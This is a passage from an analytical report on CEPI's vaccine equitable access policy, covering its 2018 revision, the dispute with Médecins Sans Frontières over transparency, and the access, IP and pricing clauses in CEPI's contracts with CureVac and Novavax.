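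The 2018 policy calls for "a price that does not limit equitable access and is sustainable to the manufacturer". These two conditions can conflict. Suppose a Lassa vaccine costs $6 a dose to make, and the health ministries that need it can pay only $4. No price would meet both conditions, and the policy does not rank one above the other.

A donor could solve the problem by paying the difference. If the manufacturer charged $7, the donor would pay $3. But a price of $12, with the donor paying $8, would also meet both conditions, because patients would get the vaccine and the manufacturer would stay in business. The public would have paid for the research and then paid the manufacturer twice its costs. A price limit close to the cost of production would rule this out.

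The older approach survived in at least one contract, which CEPI and CureVac signed on 15 February 2019, two months after the policy changed. The contract includes a cost-of-goods formula set by the Gates Foundation, which requires CureVac to exclude costs covered by CEPI or by other public or charitable grants. If a dose costs $5 to produce and grants cover $1 of that, the cost under the contract is $4. With a hypothetical margin of 20%, the price would be $4.80 instead of $6.

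So CEPI still agreed on cost formulas after the change, but a company without one in its contract no longer needed an exception from the policy. At first, outsiders could not check how common the formulas were. MSF (2019), a brief by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, noted that CEPI's summary of its agreements mentioned agreed methods for setting prices, but that no example of the contract text was public.

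### Patents and step-in rights

The rules on IP and step-in rights also moved into the contracts. CureVac's contract has separate clauses on background technology, project technology and a public health licence. Under stated conditions, CEPI can use the licence to have someone else develop or make a vaccine. In some ways these clauses are more useful than the old policy, because a court or arbitrator can enforce a contract. The *Programme Document* still describes CEPI's preference for access to IP over ownership.

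However, a contract contains only what the parties agree to, so it can be narrower than the 2017 rule. CureVac's vaccines depended partly on technology it licensed from Acuitas Therapeutics. CureVac's contract with CEPI excludes this technology from the background IP, except for a licence that covers the project's vaccine for a limited number of years. CureVac promises only reasonable efforts to extend that licence. It could hardly give CEPI rights it did not have, so a stricter policy might not have produced a better licence. But under the 2017 policy, CEPI would have had to treat the missing rights as an exception.

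Some of CEPI's own documents still referred to three policies after the change. The CureVac contract lists separate policies on equitable access, shared risks and benefits, and the management of technology. The *Programme Document* mentions three policies in its discussion of risks but lists only the equitable access policy as current. The extra titles are probably left over from earlier drafts. This cannot be confirmed from the public copy of the contract, because the schedule containing the policies is redacted.

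CEPI published other documents alongside the two-page policy, including a template funding agreement and a report on its access terms. The policy alone does not include everything CEPI asks of companies. The template is a starting point for negotiation, and a company can ask CEPI to change any clause in it.

### One clause in a negotiation

The clause on contract summaries shows most clearly how a rule differs from a principle. The 2017 policy, as quoted in Devex's *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens*, required CEPI to publish a summary of the provisions in its agreements "unless there is an exceptional reason not to, which would require board approval". CEPI expected the summaries to focus on access obligations, the sharing of risks and benefits, and the management of IP.

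Suppose a company accepts all of CEPI's access terms but wants CEPI to keep the summary secret. Under the 2017 policy, CEPI's negotiator cannot agree to this on her own. She must argue to the board that the company's reason is exceptional. The board then included Médecins Sans Frontières, a member for CEPI's first two years, according to its open letter of March 2019 (MSF (2019)). The company can expect an awkward discussion and will probably drop the request unless secrecy is very important to it. The rule limits the negotiator but also helps her, because she can honestly tell the company that the decision is not hers.

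A draft that went to the board in October 2018 removed the need for board approval, and the December policy did not restore it. The negotiator can now agree to secrecy if the company offers something in return, such as more doses for the stockpile. This trade might be good for people in an outbreak, and a strict rule would block it or delay it until the board met. But outsiders may never learn about the trade, and the next company can ask for the same treatment while offering less.

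A general promise of openness would not have the same effect as the old clause. CEPI's *Transparency and Confidentiality Policy 2.0*, which CEPI had listed among its policies by April 2019, exempts information exchanged with third parties under an explicit requirement or reasonable expectation of confidentiality. A company can create such a requirement by asking for it in the contract.

CEPI continued to publish information about its access terms after the policy changed, and by April 2019 it had summarised the access provisions of its partnership agreements for the board and the public. But companies and campaigners no longer had a guarantee that only the board could approve an exception.

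### The policy since 2018

CEPI has kept the principles-based approach. In a letter to the US campaign group Public Citizen and others, CEPI (2024) wrote that the access problems it faces "will differ from product to product and partnership to partnership". This is the best argument for leaving negotiators some discretion. A vaccine with a large market among travellers gives CEPI different options from one that only a few aid agencies will ever buy, so a uniform rule would suit one of them badly. But this argument doesn't justify letting negotiators make exceptions without the board's approval.

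The limits of the 2018 wording mattered more as CEPI took on more work. An external review of its COVID-19 agreements, published by CEPI (2022), recommended clarifying the policy's scope. CEPI had also begun to take some vaccines through to licensing. The 2018 policy treats the price of a licensed vaccine mainly as something to settle with others, which made more sense when CEPI's funding usually stopped after phase 2.

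CEPI's board asked for a broader statement, which became the *Equitable Access Framework* (2023). The framework draws on CEPI's experience during the pandemic and names transparency, diversity and inclusion as core principles. CEPI has also widened its definition of equitable access, which in *Enabling equitable access* now covers "epidemic or pandemic vaccines".

The policy remained in use after the framework. CEPI's *Equitable Access Committee Terms of Reference* (2026) still says the committee's members should have experience relevant to the matters in the Equitable Access Policy. The committee's secretary, who prepares its work, is CEPI's executive director of access and business development, a job that combines access with making deals.

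## Why the policy was revised, and the dispute that followed

CEPI's interim board had asked for a review of the 2017 access policy after one year, so a second version was likely. CEPI and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) disagreed about why the new version was so much shorter. MSF believed that CEPI had given in to vaccine companies. CEPI maintained that the 2017 rules had kept useful companies away and that it could secure more access by negotiating each contract. After 2019 the dispute shifted to the contracts, and to whether anyone outside CEPI should be able to read their access terms.

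### The review of 2018

Legal experts from the World Health Organization, Wellcome and MSF had helped develop the first policy, according to MSF's *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019). Six manufacturers had taken part in planning CEPI, but MSF does not mention any company working on the policy.

By the end of the first year, in February 2018, CEPI had little experience of using the policy. In January 2019, Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, put its total commitments at just over $270 million (Fletcher, 2019, *CEPI Board Reaffirms Commitment To Safeguard Access To New Vaccines*). Two months later, CEPI said it had committed up to $350 million "over the past year". Nearly all of its early contracts therefore seem to date from after the first year. The review could draw on negotiations and complaints, but on little evidence of how signed contracts had worked out.

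CEPI invited outside comments on a revised text, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Achieving Equitable Access to Vaccines* records. In a response that was still friendly in tone, MSF (2018) called the public investment in CEPI a historic opportunity and urged CEPI to keep its first commitments on price and intellectual property (IP).

Over the summer MSF also proposed an Access Advisory Committee of outside experts to review CEPI's agreements with commercial developers and judge whether they protected access. The committee could have worked with flexible or fixed terms, because it would have judged each contract on its merits. CEPI could therefore have accepted the proposal and still dropped the rules that companies disliked.

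### What the companies objected to

The companies complained in private, and the main public account of their complaints is *Finding equipoise*, a defence of the revision by CEPI's Huneycutt, Hatchett and colleagues. The paper reports serious concerns among multinational vaccine companies, chiefly about IP and step-in rights. The companies feared losing control of their background IP, and believed that the policy's terms were non-negotiable and that it was a poor fit for a competitive business.

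Fear of losing control of its background IP can lead a manufacturer to refuse CEPI's money. Suppose a company sells $500 million of a travel vaccine a year and uses the same production method for a Lassa candidate. CEPI covers the cost of the Lassa work and allows a profit of $3 million. If the company sees a 1% chance that CEPI will one day hand the method to a rival, and expects this to cost it a year of travel vaccine sales, its expected loss is $5 million. Because that is more than the $3 million profit, the company does better by refusing the money.

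A start-up with the same method and nothing on the market has no such sales to lose, and CEPI's grant may pay most of its staff. This would explain why multinationals objected most loudly. It also means that the companies with the most factories and the most experience licensing vaccines were the hardest to attract on these terms.

The 2017 policy was narrower than companies feared. CEPI asked only for the background IP that a project needed, and its step-in rights applied when an awardee stopped work. A contract could also have limited the new developer to using that IP for the Lassa vaccine. But such a limit protects patents better than know-how. Once a rival's engineers have learned a production method, the original company has to trust them not to use it elsewhere, or prove in court that they did.

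The complaint that the terms were non-negotiable could arise even though the policy allowed case-by-case exceptions, because a company's lawyers read the published text before anyone at CEPI can explain how flexible it is. If they conclude that the terms are fixed, the company may never ask for an exception it could have had. CEPI could have addressed this without removing the rules, for example by publishing the grounds on which it would grant exceptions.

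Vaccine companies keep their production costs secret from competitors and buyers. Under an agreed method for calculating the cost of a dose, a company must show CEPI some of its accounts, and other buyers can learn from a public summary what the company conceded. A health ministry that learns of a low price for one vaccine can ask for the same margin on another, which gives ministries a good reason to favor publication.

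### The vote in December

The board discussed a revised draft in October 2018, and MSF again objected that the draft weakened the policy. The meeting was the last for Joanne Liu, MSF's international president, before her board term ended. CEPI sent the board members a text in November and asked for written comments. The board adopted the final version in December.

MSF had assumed the board would take Liu's criticisms into account. But Katy Athersuch, a policy adviser at MSF, told Devex that the version adopted in December was even weaker than the October draft. On disclosure, the October draft had only removed the need for board approval to withhold a summary. Under the December version, CEPI's staff would summarise the agreements to help the board oversee them. Athersuch objected that the board would see only these summaries, not the agreements, and only after CEPI had signed.

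She also questioned the vote. The board had twelve voting seats, but only seven voting members attended. The absentees included Peter Piot, director of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and Gagandeep Kang, a vaccine researcher in Vellore, India. Athersuch had expected both to speak up for developing countries.

Kang disagreed, writing to Devex that the board had discussed the documents extensively in person, by email and by phone, and that the short policy clearly stated CEPI's commitment to access. Her reply weakens the suggestion that the absences changed the result, at least in her case. But she also thought the board should trust CEPI's management to negotiate well, which MSF was unwilling to do without written rules.

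MSF's other complaint about the board has held up better. Liu's departure left the board without a civil society member. The committee that shortlisted new members was chaired by Rajeev Venkayya, who ran the vaccine business of Takeda, one of the manufacturers that had helped to plan CEPI. Athersuch asked whether anyone would let MSF choose the industry representative. CEPI answered that Venkayya shared the work with four others, including people from the Gates Foundation and the German research ministry. That is a fair answer to the charge that industry controlled the choice, but it doesn't explain why the seat went unfilled after MSF had suggested several people for it. Devex reported that an external review later recommended that the board include representatives of civil society and of low- and middle-income countries.

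### The open letter and CEPI's reply

On 5 March 2019, two days before the board met in Tokyo, MSF published its letter. Liu and Els Torreele, who directed MSF's campaign on access to medicines, asked the board to start revising the policy at once and to be ready to adopt a new version in June.

Their main objection was that CEPI no longer guaranteed an affordable price for the vaccines it funded. They also argued that the policy gave donors no basis for holding CEPI to account for the price and IP terms it agreed with companies. They criticised the board for leaving the detail to implementation guidance that CEPI's staff would write and keep secret.

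Donors sit on the board and could in principle ask to see a contract, but the 2018 policy gives them less to check it against than the 2017 policy did. Suppose a German official reads a contract and finds that the company may charge $9 for a dose that costs $6 to make. Under the 2017 policy, she could at least have asked which method CEPI and the company had agreed for calculating the cost, and what limit they had set. Under the 2018 policy, she would have to argue about whether $9 "limits" access, and CEPI's negotiators could reply that a lower price was not sustainable for the manufacturer.

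MSF's argument was weaker where it implied that the first policy had provided a guarantee, because it complained in the same letter that the board had never made sure CEPI used the policy in its contracts. If so, the enforceable commitments that MSF wanted back had been written into the policy but mostly not into contracts.

In its first answer, on 6 March, CEPI called the old policy too prescriptive and a barrier to potential partners, according to CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines*. Two days later it issued a longer statement, which the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *exchange of letters between MSF and CEPI* reprints in full. CEPI said in it that it would write access into legally binding agreements and choose the means to suit each partner. One contract might set requirements on price for affected populations, and another might ensure that data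 and materials were quickly available to other researchers.

There is a good argument for varying the clauses by partner. A university working on an early Lassa candidate won't sell any vaccine, so a price clause does little, while a duty to share data and samples does a lot. For a company with a vaccine in phase 2, the price clause matters more. Requiring the same clauses from both would waste effort.

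But CEPI also claimed that access would now be delivered "in all circumstances not just those specified in the previous policy". The two-page policy defined access only for outbreaks, and nothing in it supports such a broad promise.

In Tokyo, the board stood by the policy. Its chair, Jane Halton, told Health Policy Watch that the board had considered MSF's concerns in great detail and valued the group's role in pushing CEPI to do better. She promised that by the end of March CEPI would publish how its signed agreements would achieve access, and would keep doing so regularly.

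CEPI then published a summary of its agreements, a plan for securing access in future ones, and its template contract. In an accompanying article for CEPI, Hatchett listed five elements that he said all its partnering agreements contained:

- access to the vaccine for people in affected countries during an outbreak, whether or not they can pay
- measures to make sure that somebody completes the project
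- a way to calculate and share commercial returns
- open access to data and samples
- regular oversight of whether the developer keeps its promises on access

The publication partly answered MSF's complaint about secrecy, because outsiders could now see what CEPI asked for at the start of a negotiation, though not the terms it finally agreed to. In August 2019 MSF's *The wrong prescription for vaccine access* accused CEPI of still avoiding concrete commitments. In the full brief, MSF objected that the new documents made only vague references to affordable access, while the original policy had set detailed requirements for handling IP during an epidemic.

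### Did the rules keep companies away?

CEPI's defence rests on a trade-off between how many developers sign and what each one agrees to. Suppose eight developers would sign under strict rules, all accepting a price limit, and sixteen would sign under flexible principles. CEPI secures a larger number of affordable vaccines with the principles only if it negotiates a price limit with more than eight of the sixteen. If it manages this with six, it has funded twice as many projects and secured fewer affordable vaccines, though the other ten vaccines may still be worth having in an outbreak.

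Neither CEPI's reply to MSF nor Hatchett's article named a company that stayed away, or gave a number beyond "many potential partners". A company that declined CEPI's money had no reason to announce it, and CEPI had a good reason not to embarrass a firm it still hoped to recruit. The lack of names therefore does not count strongly against the claim that companies stayed away, but nobody outside CEPI can check that claim.

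The old policy did not stop CEPI from signing contracts. By January 2019, it had nine partnership agreements covering seventeen vaccines. Most of the nine probably date from before the vote, which took place only a month earlier. Hatchett told Fletcher that the partners ranged from academic institutions and biotech firms to large multinational corporations, though Fletcher's report does not list them. At least some multinational involvement was therefore possible while the old policy was formally in force.

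However, these agreements are poor evidence that companies accepted the old rules. CEPI could grant exceptions, it was already revising the policy during 2018, and MSF itself complained that the policy had not shaped the contracts. A company that signed that autumn may have accepted every term or hardly any. If CEPI did not apply the rules, MSF cannot easily use the nine agreements to show that the rules worked, and CEPI cannot easily show that its experience with them was bad. Still, publishing the rules could have been enough to put companies off.

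CureVac signed on 15 February 2019, two months after the policy changed, but it is doubtful that the change led it to sign. The two sides had probably been negotiating for some time already. CureVac also accepted a cost formula and a public health licence, terms close to those the 2017 policy required.

CEPI's commitments grew quickly after the change, from about $350 million in March 2019 to as much as $706 million in December, according to Huneycutt and colleagues. The number of vaccines did not rise, as CEPI counted 21 in development in March and 19 candidates and three platforms in December. The extra money may have gone to later and more expensive stages of the same projects, or to calls for proposals that CEPI had planned anyway. In January, for example, it had opened a $48 million call for Rift Valley fever and chikungunya vaccines.

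Large companies expect to earn almost nothing from vaccines for diseases such as Lassa, and this probably deters them more than the rules did. CEPI was created because of this problem. After the rules were removed, a review of CEPI's work published by CEPI (2021) still identified further collaboration with multinational companies as an area for development. AstraZeneca and Moderna had taken CEPI's money by then, but the COVID-19 pandemic had changed what a vaccine was worth, so their decisions provide little evidence about the policy's effect.

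Multinationals may also not have been the partners who would deliver the most access. According to CEPI, external reviewers of its COVID-19 agreements found that the most successful ones for access were with smaller companies and universities. CEPI still needed large manufacturers because few universities can produce a hundred million doses.

CEPI's claim is plausible for some large companies but unproven as a general account. CEPI has the records to settle most of the question, either by listing the companies it approached in 2017 and 2018 and the terms each one refused, or by comparing contracts signed before and after the vote.

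Even if the claim is true, it supports only some of the changes. A fear of losing control over background IP is a reason to make the IP terms negotiable, but not to let staff withhold a summary without asking the board. CEPI needed a separate argument for that change, that companies give better terms when the terms stay confidential, and did not make it in full until 2024.

### The Equitable Access Committee

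The board responded to the criticism mainly by setting up the Equitable Access Committee, made up of board members, which was in place by January 2020. In a note added to its letter that March, MSF said the committee reviewed all funding agreements. It called the committee an encouraging step and said it was cautiously optimistic, although CEPI had not changed the policy.

MSF credited the committee with more power than its terms of reference gave it. The committee's role was to advise the board and the chief executive on how CEPI was carrying out the access policy, including its approach to funding agreements. It could demand information from CEPI's staff and investigate anything within its remit. It had no standing power to approve or reject a contract, but the board could delegate decisions to it.

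The board approved new terms in March 2026. The table compares CEPI's earlier version with CEPI's current one.

| Matter | Earlier terms | Terms of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five, all from the board | At least four from the board, plus any experts the board appoints |
| Outside experts | Can attend by invitation | Can also become voting members, usually for three years |
| Access policy | Advises on implementation | Also leads periodic revisions |
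| Transparency | No specific duty | Ensures that CEPI meets its transparency objectives on access |
| Report to the board | Once a year | At every board meeting |
| Public record | Summary as soon as practicable after each meeting | Summary of meetings, with no deadline |

The board can now appoint experts with a vote to the committee, which brings it closer to what MSF proposed in 2018. It still falls some way short of that proposal, because the board chooses the experts and need not appoint any. The committee can use its delegated powers only when three board members are present. The director of access and business development has replaced the chief executive as the committee's secretary.

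The committee's members have sometimes sided with CEPI's critics. On 17 January 2020, less than a week before CEPI announced its first three investments in coronavirus vaccines, they told CEPI's staff that affordability and transparency were critically important. According to the minutes, quoted in Public Citizen's *Covax's Choices* (2020), they also wanted CEPI to be clearer about how it applied its access policy "in a way that has teeth". The committee is part of CEPI's board, which had rejected much the same request from MSF ten months earlier. CEPI deserves credit for publishing the minutes, without which the campaigners could not have quoted the remark.

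At other times the committee has struggled to meet. In February 2023, when it discussed the plan for publicising the Equitable Access Framework, too few members attended to endorse the previous meeting's minutes, according to CEPI's public summary (2023). CEPI's staff asked for advice on how to present the framework and stressed that it continued existing work and was not a new policy. The members present could still comment, because the rules require a larger attendance only for decisions.

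External reviewers have praised the committee. The 2022 review of the COVID-19 agreements, which CEPI commissioned on the committee's advice, called its relationship with management "focused and efficient". A later review of the chikungunya agreements, published by CEPI (2025), found that the committee had responded nimbly. But this praise is for how well the committee works with management, and MSF had wanted someone independent of management to check the contracts.

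According to CEPI (2024), the Executive and Investment Committee reviews the access terms of every agreement worth more than $20 million before CEPI signs it. The Equitable Access Committee mainly monitors the terms and receives detailed summaries. The threshold is a sensible way to save the board's time, but it excludes the kind of deal in which CEPI can ask for the most, such as a $10 million grant to a small company with an early candidate. If CEPI accepts weak terms at that stage, it can improve them in a later, larger agreement only if the company still needs the money.

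### The letter of December 2023

On 7 December 2023, MSF's access campaign returned to the subject with the People's Vaccine Alliance and the US groups Public Citizen and Health GAP. Governments had paid for COVID-19 vaccines with few conditions attached, and the groups feared that CEPI would repeat what they saw as a mistake when preparing for the next pandemic. Peter Maybarduk of Public Citizen said that people needed to understand the terms of such investments as well as their size (Green, 2023, *Vaccine org CEPI under pressure to share pricing agreements*).

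In Public Citizen's *Letter to CEPI*, the groups asked above all to see the terms that affect access. They asked how CEPI kept prices affordable, for instance by auditing production costs and limiting the mark-up, and which supplies it had secured for low- and middle-income countries, including stockpiles of unlicensed doses. They also asked for the terms under which awardees must license their IP and teach other manufacturers to make the vaccine.

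They argued that CEPI's announcements were too uneven to serve as a substitute. CEPI mentioned commitments to transfer technology when it announced funding for the University of Oxford in August 2023 and for the company Emervax in October, but not in its announcements about BioNTech and Moderna. A reader could not tell whether CEPI had failed to obtain such commitments from the two larger companies, had decided they were unnecessary, or had left them out of the press release.

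The four groups' most specific example was BioNTech's mpox vaccine. CEPI had announced that the vaccine would be available to low- and middle-income countries at an affordable price, but had not explained how that price would be set or monitored. In its May 2023 framework, CEPI had said it was increasingly seeking a cost-plus price for these countries, with a right to check the costs where possible. It also wanted Gavi and other designated buyers to pay no more than the lowest price charged to anyone else in those countries. The four groups asked whether BioNTech's contract contained these terms.

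Hatchett replied on 9 February 2024 without mentioning BioNTech. He said CEPI's partners do not permit it to publish agreements in full because the agreements contain proprietary and financial details. He argued that CEPI gets better terms from capable companies by promising confidentiality than it would with full transparency, and that it would lose the trust of both awardees and donors if it broke that promise.

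Confidentiality could help CEPI in the way Hatchett described. A large company might be willing to supply a Nipah vaccine at cost only if its customers for other vaccines never find out. If CEPI insisted on publication, it might lose the offer. But secrecy also protects a company that has refused to supply at cost and would rather not defend this in public. And it prevents CEPI from showing a good agreement to the next company as an example of its normal funding terms. Whether CEPI gains or loses overall depends on which situation is more common. Hatchett gave no example, though he could hardly have given one without revealing confidential terms.

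He also defended keeping more information secret than the groups mainly wanted published. CEPI could publish the clause that caps a price at cost plus 15% without disclosing the cost, and the number of doses reserved for a stockpile without revealing how the company makes them. Some companies might object to publishing these terms too, but the letter contains no separate reason for withholding them.

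Hatchett's strongest answer to MSF's old complaint about accountability was that CEPI's board and investors receive detailed summaries of the access terms and can ask for any agreement in full. He said the investors are satisfied with how CEPI negotiates and oversees its contracts. He added that CEPI had already taken legal action when a partner threatened not to comply with its access obligations, but he did not name the partner.

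The governments that fund CEPI can check its contracts, but their citizens have to rely on what CEPI publishes. So do the health ministries that may need the vaccines, many of which are not donors. A Nigerian official has no right to see what CEPI has secured in a Lassa vaccine contract, although Nigeria has more at stake than a donor such as Germany.

### What CEPI publishes now

CEPI's board approved its *Transparency and Confidentiality Policy* in November 2018, a month before the access policy changed. Under the transparency policy, the public can see any information about CEPI's programmes unless a defined exception applies. CEPI must also publish a non-confidential summary of each technical agreement.

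That summary must cover the technical work and the overall budget but not the access obligations, which is narrower than what was intended under the 2017 policy. CEPI can therefore publish a summary of every agreement, as its disclosure policy requires, without disclosing anything about price.

The chief executive usually decides what to release, and the board handles cases that carry serious legal or reputational risk. In exceptional circumstances, the board can disclose confidential information if the public benefit outweighs the likely harm, for instance to avert an imminent danger to public health. As worded, this power even covers information that the law or a contract forbids CEPI to release, which may be a drafting error. The four groups cited this public-interest test in their letter and asked CEPI to broaden its policy so that it would publish access terms routinely. Hatchett did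 not address the test in his reply.

CEPI publishes more about access than its disclosure policy requires. Its equitable access page summarizes the requirements in its funding agreements for COVID-19 vaccines and for its core portfolio of epidemic vaccines. CEPI also publishes a dashboard of elements it may discuss with applicants, such as stockpiles, affordable pricing and technology transfer. In 2024 Hatchett promised to commission an external review of the agreements for CEPI's priority diseases, like the one of its COVID-19 agreements. The 2025 review covers the agreements for one of those diseases, chikungunya.

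These documents describe the kinds of commitment CEPI seeks and summarize the ones it says it has obtained. The exact wording is harder to find, and the strength of an access commitment depends heavily on it. For example, a summary may record that a company must offer an "affordable" price, but that term provides much less protection if the contract lets the company decide what is affordable.

Some of the wording becomes public by other routes. CEPI's edition of the review of the COVID-19 agreements shows that the reviewers listed companies' securities filings among their sources. Anyone can also read a redacted copy of CureVac's agreement, and its licence clauses and cost formula are much of what the four groups had asked CEPI to disclose.

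## How access terms work inside a CEPI contract

A CEPI contract runs for years, and its access terms take effect at different points. CEPI can withhold a payment within months of signing, but a price limit matters only if the vaccine works and someone wants to buy it.

Two contracts show how this works in practice. CureVac made its agreement with CEPI public by filing it with US securities regulators in July 2020 (Law Insider, *CureVac N.V. Sample Contracts*). The agreement provides up to $34.0 million over three years for an automated system that makes RNA vaccines, which use genetic material to make the body's own cells produce a piece of the virus. The first planned vaccine was against Lassa fever. The other contract, CEPI and Novavax's *Outbreak Response Funding Agreement (Step 2)* (2020), is for a COVID-19 vaccine. CEPI announced up to $384 million for Novavax in May 2020 and wanted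 doses as quickly as possible. The companies blacked out most of the numbers before filing, but how the terms work is still clear.

### Payments and monitoring

CEPI divides CureVac's project into work packages and pays for each six months of work in advance. To receive the next payment, CureVac must send CEPI two quarterly reports and up-to-date accounts. After each package, a committee chosen by CEPI reviews the results, and CEPI decides whether to fund the next one. When they signed the contract, CEPI and CureVac had agreed on only three packages, and CEPI owed nothing for the rest until both sides had signed those.

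CureVac has a stronger reason to report than BioProtection Systems had under Canada's licence, because it must report whenever it asks CEPI for money. But that reason lasts only as long as the company needs the money.

A joint monitoring group follows the work between reviews. Novavax's group can approve short delays and changes to the development plan, but it cannot declare the project finished. CEPI can also send independent experts to CureVac's site, along with observers from CEPI's donors. CureVac may object to an expert who works for a competitor if it has good reason to fear that its secrets would be exposed.

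CureVac needs CEPI's consent before it takes anyone else's money for the project, which stops a later funder from attaching conflicting conditions. Novavax only has to notify CEPI. This difference mattered when the US government soon awarded Novavax $1.6 billion, because Public Citizen could not tell how the award fitted with CEPI's terms.

### Who owns the technology

Both companies keep their background IP and own the project IP. CEPI gets a licence to all of this IP but cannot use it to make vaccines until a trigger occurs. Unless that happens, only each company and the manufacturers it has agreed to work with can make its vaccine.

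The contract also excludes CureVac's "RNA Optimizer Toolkit", a method for designing the genetic sequence in a vaccine, from the material CureVac must hand to other manufacturers. CureVac instead promises to make reasonable efforts to design sequences for a limited number of diseases that CEPI names, without sharing the method with CEPI.

This is a good answer to companies' fear of losing their know-how to a rival, but it leaves CEPI dependent on CureVac for every new sequence. If CureVac went bankrupt, another manufacturer could make the existing vaccine but might struggle to adapt it to a new virus.

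CureVac also needs CEPI's written consent before using project IP against epidemic diseases in a way that conflicts with CEPI's mission or policies. Public Citizen argued in 2020 that CEPI could use this clause to stop CureVac from selling mainly to rich countries while poorer ones had worse outbreaks. This is plausible because CEPI's access policy promises vaccines first to the people who need them to end an outbreak. But CureVac has to seek consent only "to the extent it is contractually able to do so", and the contract overrides the policies wherever they conflict.

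### Data and publication

CureVac must send its data to CEPI in near real time and share them publicly, including negative results. Other researchers can find a description of the data online and request access, which an independent reviewer grants or refuses. Any paper from the project must be free to read on publication. Novavax must submit its clinical trial data for publication and give the results to the health ministry of the country concerned within twelve months of each final study report.

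CureVac does not have to publish manufacturing know-how that contains its background IP, and the joint monitoring group must decide whether any other know-how can be published.

CEPI can also send samples to a neutral laboratory to compare CureVac's vaccine with others it funds. The results are confidential, and CureVac can see only those for its own products. CEPI therefore learns which of its vaccines produces the strongest immune response, but a scientist choosing between two approaches to Lassa may not. This secrecy probably makes companies more willing to hand over samples, but it keeps some of the most useful data out of the open access rules.

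### Supply commitments

CureVac's contract sets a timetable for an outbreak. CureVac has a set number of weeks to start a trial in people, then a further period to show a promising immune response, and a final one to deliver a fixed quantity of doses to the affected country. CureVac only has to make reasonable efforts to meet the timetable, and CEPI has to fund the work.

The public copy of CureVac's contract omits the numbers, but CEPI describes a closely similar clause in an agreement with an unnamed partner, which must release 100,000 doses within eight weeks of showing clinical benefit. CEPI's early agreements typically provided for reserves of 100,000 to 200,000 doses. That is ample for an efficacy trial like the one in Guinea, which vaccinated fewer than 6,000 people, but far too little for a national campaign.

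For COVID-19, CEPI needed much larger quantities. Novavax agreed to offer a share of its production to COVAX, the international scheme for buying and distributing COVID-19 vaccines, and not to make conflicting promises to other buyers. But the sale itself required a separate agreement, which Novavax only had to negotiate "in good faith". If the two sides had failed to agree, that duty would not have guaranteed COVAX any doses.

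CEPI also offered Novavax an interest-free loan of up to $142.5 million to reserve factory capacity and buy materials. Novavax repays it from whatever it earns above its production costs. If it borrows $20 million and sells ten million doses at $5 each, and each dose costs $4 to make, it has $10 million to repay half the loan. If CEPI and Novavax decide not to use a reserved factory, CEPI cancels the loan and can give the factory time to another company's vaccine. CEPI bears the cost of failure, as it would with a grant, but recovers its money if the vaccine sells well.

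### How to calculate a price

A cost-plus price begins with the cost of making a dose. Let *F* be the factory's fixed costs for a year, *v* the additional cost of each dose, and *Q* the number of doses. The cost per dose is:

c = F/Q + v

If CEPI and the company agree on a profit margin *m*, the price is:

p = c × (1 + m)

With tiered pricing, richer buyers pay more, so that poorer ones can pay less. If three groups of countries buy q₁, q₂ and q₃ doses at prices p₁, p₂ and p₃, the company earns the same total as under cost-plus pricing when:

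p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ = (1 + m) × (F + vQ)

A hypothetical vaccine has fixed costs of $12 million a year, an additional cost of $2 a dose and a margin of 20% over cost. At six million doses a year, each dose costs $4 to make and sells for $4.80, which brings in $28.8 million. The table shows tiered prices that raise the same amount, and the effect if every group buys half as many doses.

| Buyers (invented example) | Doses a year | Cost-plus price | Tiered price | Cost-plus price at half the volume | Tiered price at half the volume |
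|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 3 million | $4.80 | $3.00 | $7.20 | $3.00 |
| Middle-income countries | 2 million | $4.80 | $5.00 | $7.20 | $5.00 |
| High-income countries | 1 million | $4.80 | $9.80 | $7.20 | $24.20 |

If volume halves, the same fixed costs are spread over fewer doses, so each dose costs $6 to make. The cost-plus price rises by half, even though the company hasn't become greedier or less efficient. If the tiers protect poorer countries from the increase, rich countries have to pay almost two and a half times as much as before. This is a serious problem for vaccines against rare outbreaks, because demand may be high one year and almost zero the next.

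Tiered pricing also depends on rich buyers, and a Lassa vaccine would have few. If high-income countries bought none of the hypothetical vaccine and the other two groups bought the original five million doses, the company would need $26.4 million but receive only $19 million. A donor would have to supply the other $7.4 million, or poorer countries would have to pay more.

Buyers can undermine tiered pricing by reselling cheap doses in another country. CEPI therefore agreed to make reasonable efforts to keep doses made under its contract with CureVac inside the affected countries, for example by labelling the packages. This protects CureVac's other markets and makes it easier for the company to accept a low price.

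Cost-plus pricing with a percentage margin rewards high costs. In the invented example, the company earns 80 cents a dose when production costs $4 and $1.20 when it costs $6. CEPI could remove this incentive by agreeing on a fixed profit per dose, but it relies on checking the costs instead. Novavax must report its production costs to the joint monitoring group and discuss any decision about the product that could raise them. CEPI can also pay an outside auditor to examine the figures.

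### What the contracts say about price

Neither contract's public clauses contain a complete price formula. Several clauses in CureVac's contract refer to a pricing method in CEPI's access policy, but the policy in force when the two sides signed no longer contained one. The only remaining formula is the Gates Foundation's, which determines the production costs CureVac may count. That formula is redacted, and no public clause limits how much CureVac may add to those costs.

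Novavax accepted a looser standard. Its price must be reasonable enough to give people access and still provide manufacturers with "an appropriate return on investment". Under the contract, a purchase by COVAX "shall be considered to have satisfied the pricing requirements". If COVAX agreed to a high price because it urgently needed doses, CEPI could no longer object. This clause would make sense if COVAX were a strong buyer with several good vaccines to choose from, but in a shortage it removes a protection when buyers need it most.

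### Sharing commercial benefits

CEPI and CureVac agreed to set their shares of any commercial benefit in a separate contract, taking into account what each side contributed, the charitable nature of CEPI's money and the benefit to the public. The main contract gives no percentage.

CEPI's contract with CureVac lets CEPI share only in benefits from products made by or for CEPI, against the diseases the contract covers, in countries that have an outbreak or are at risk of one. If CureVac used the manufacturing system to produce a seasonal flu vaccine for Europe, CEPI would receive nothing, even though it had helped pay for the system.

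CEPI's share is therefore largest where the least money can be made. A company will object less to sharing profits it does not expect, which may be why CureVac agreed. But CEPI cannot count on such clauses to pay for its failures.

### Ending the contract

CEPI or CureVac can end their contract if the other goes bankrupt or commits a serious breach and does not correct it in time. CEPI can also end the contract if CureVac harms CEPI's mission or reputation, or if CureVac gets a new owner, unless the owner confirms in writing that it has the money and expertise to continue. Canada's Ebola vaccine licence had no comparable protection.

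If CEPI ends the contract for one of these reasons, CureVac must return unspent money and transfer its regulatory files at its own expense. CEPI keeps its licence, but CureVac no longer has to supply doses in an outbreak, so CEPI would need another manufacturer.

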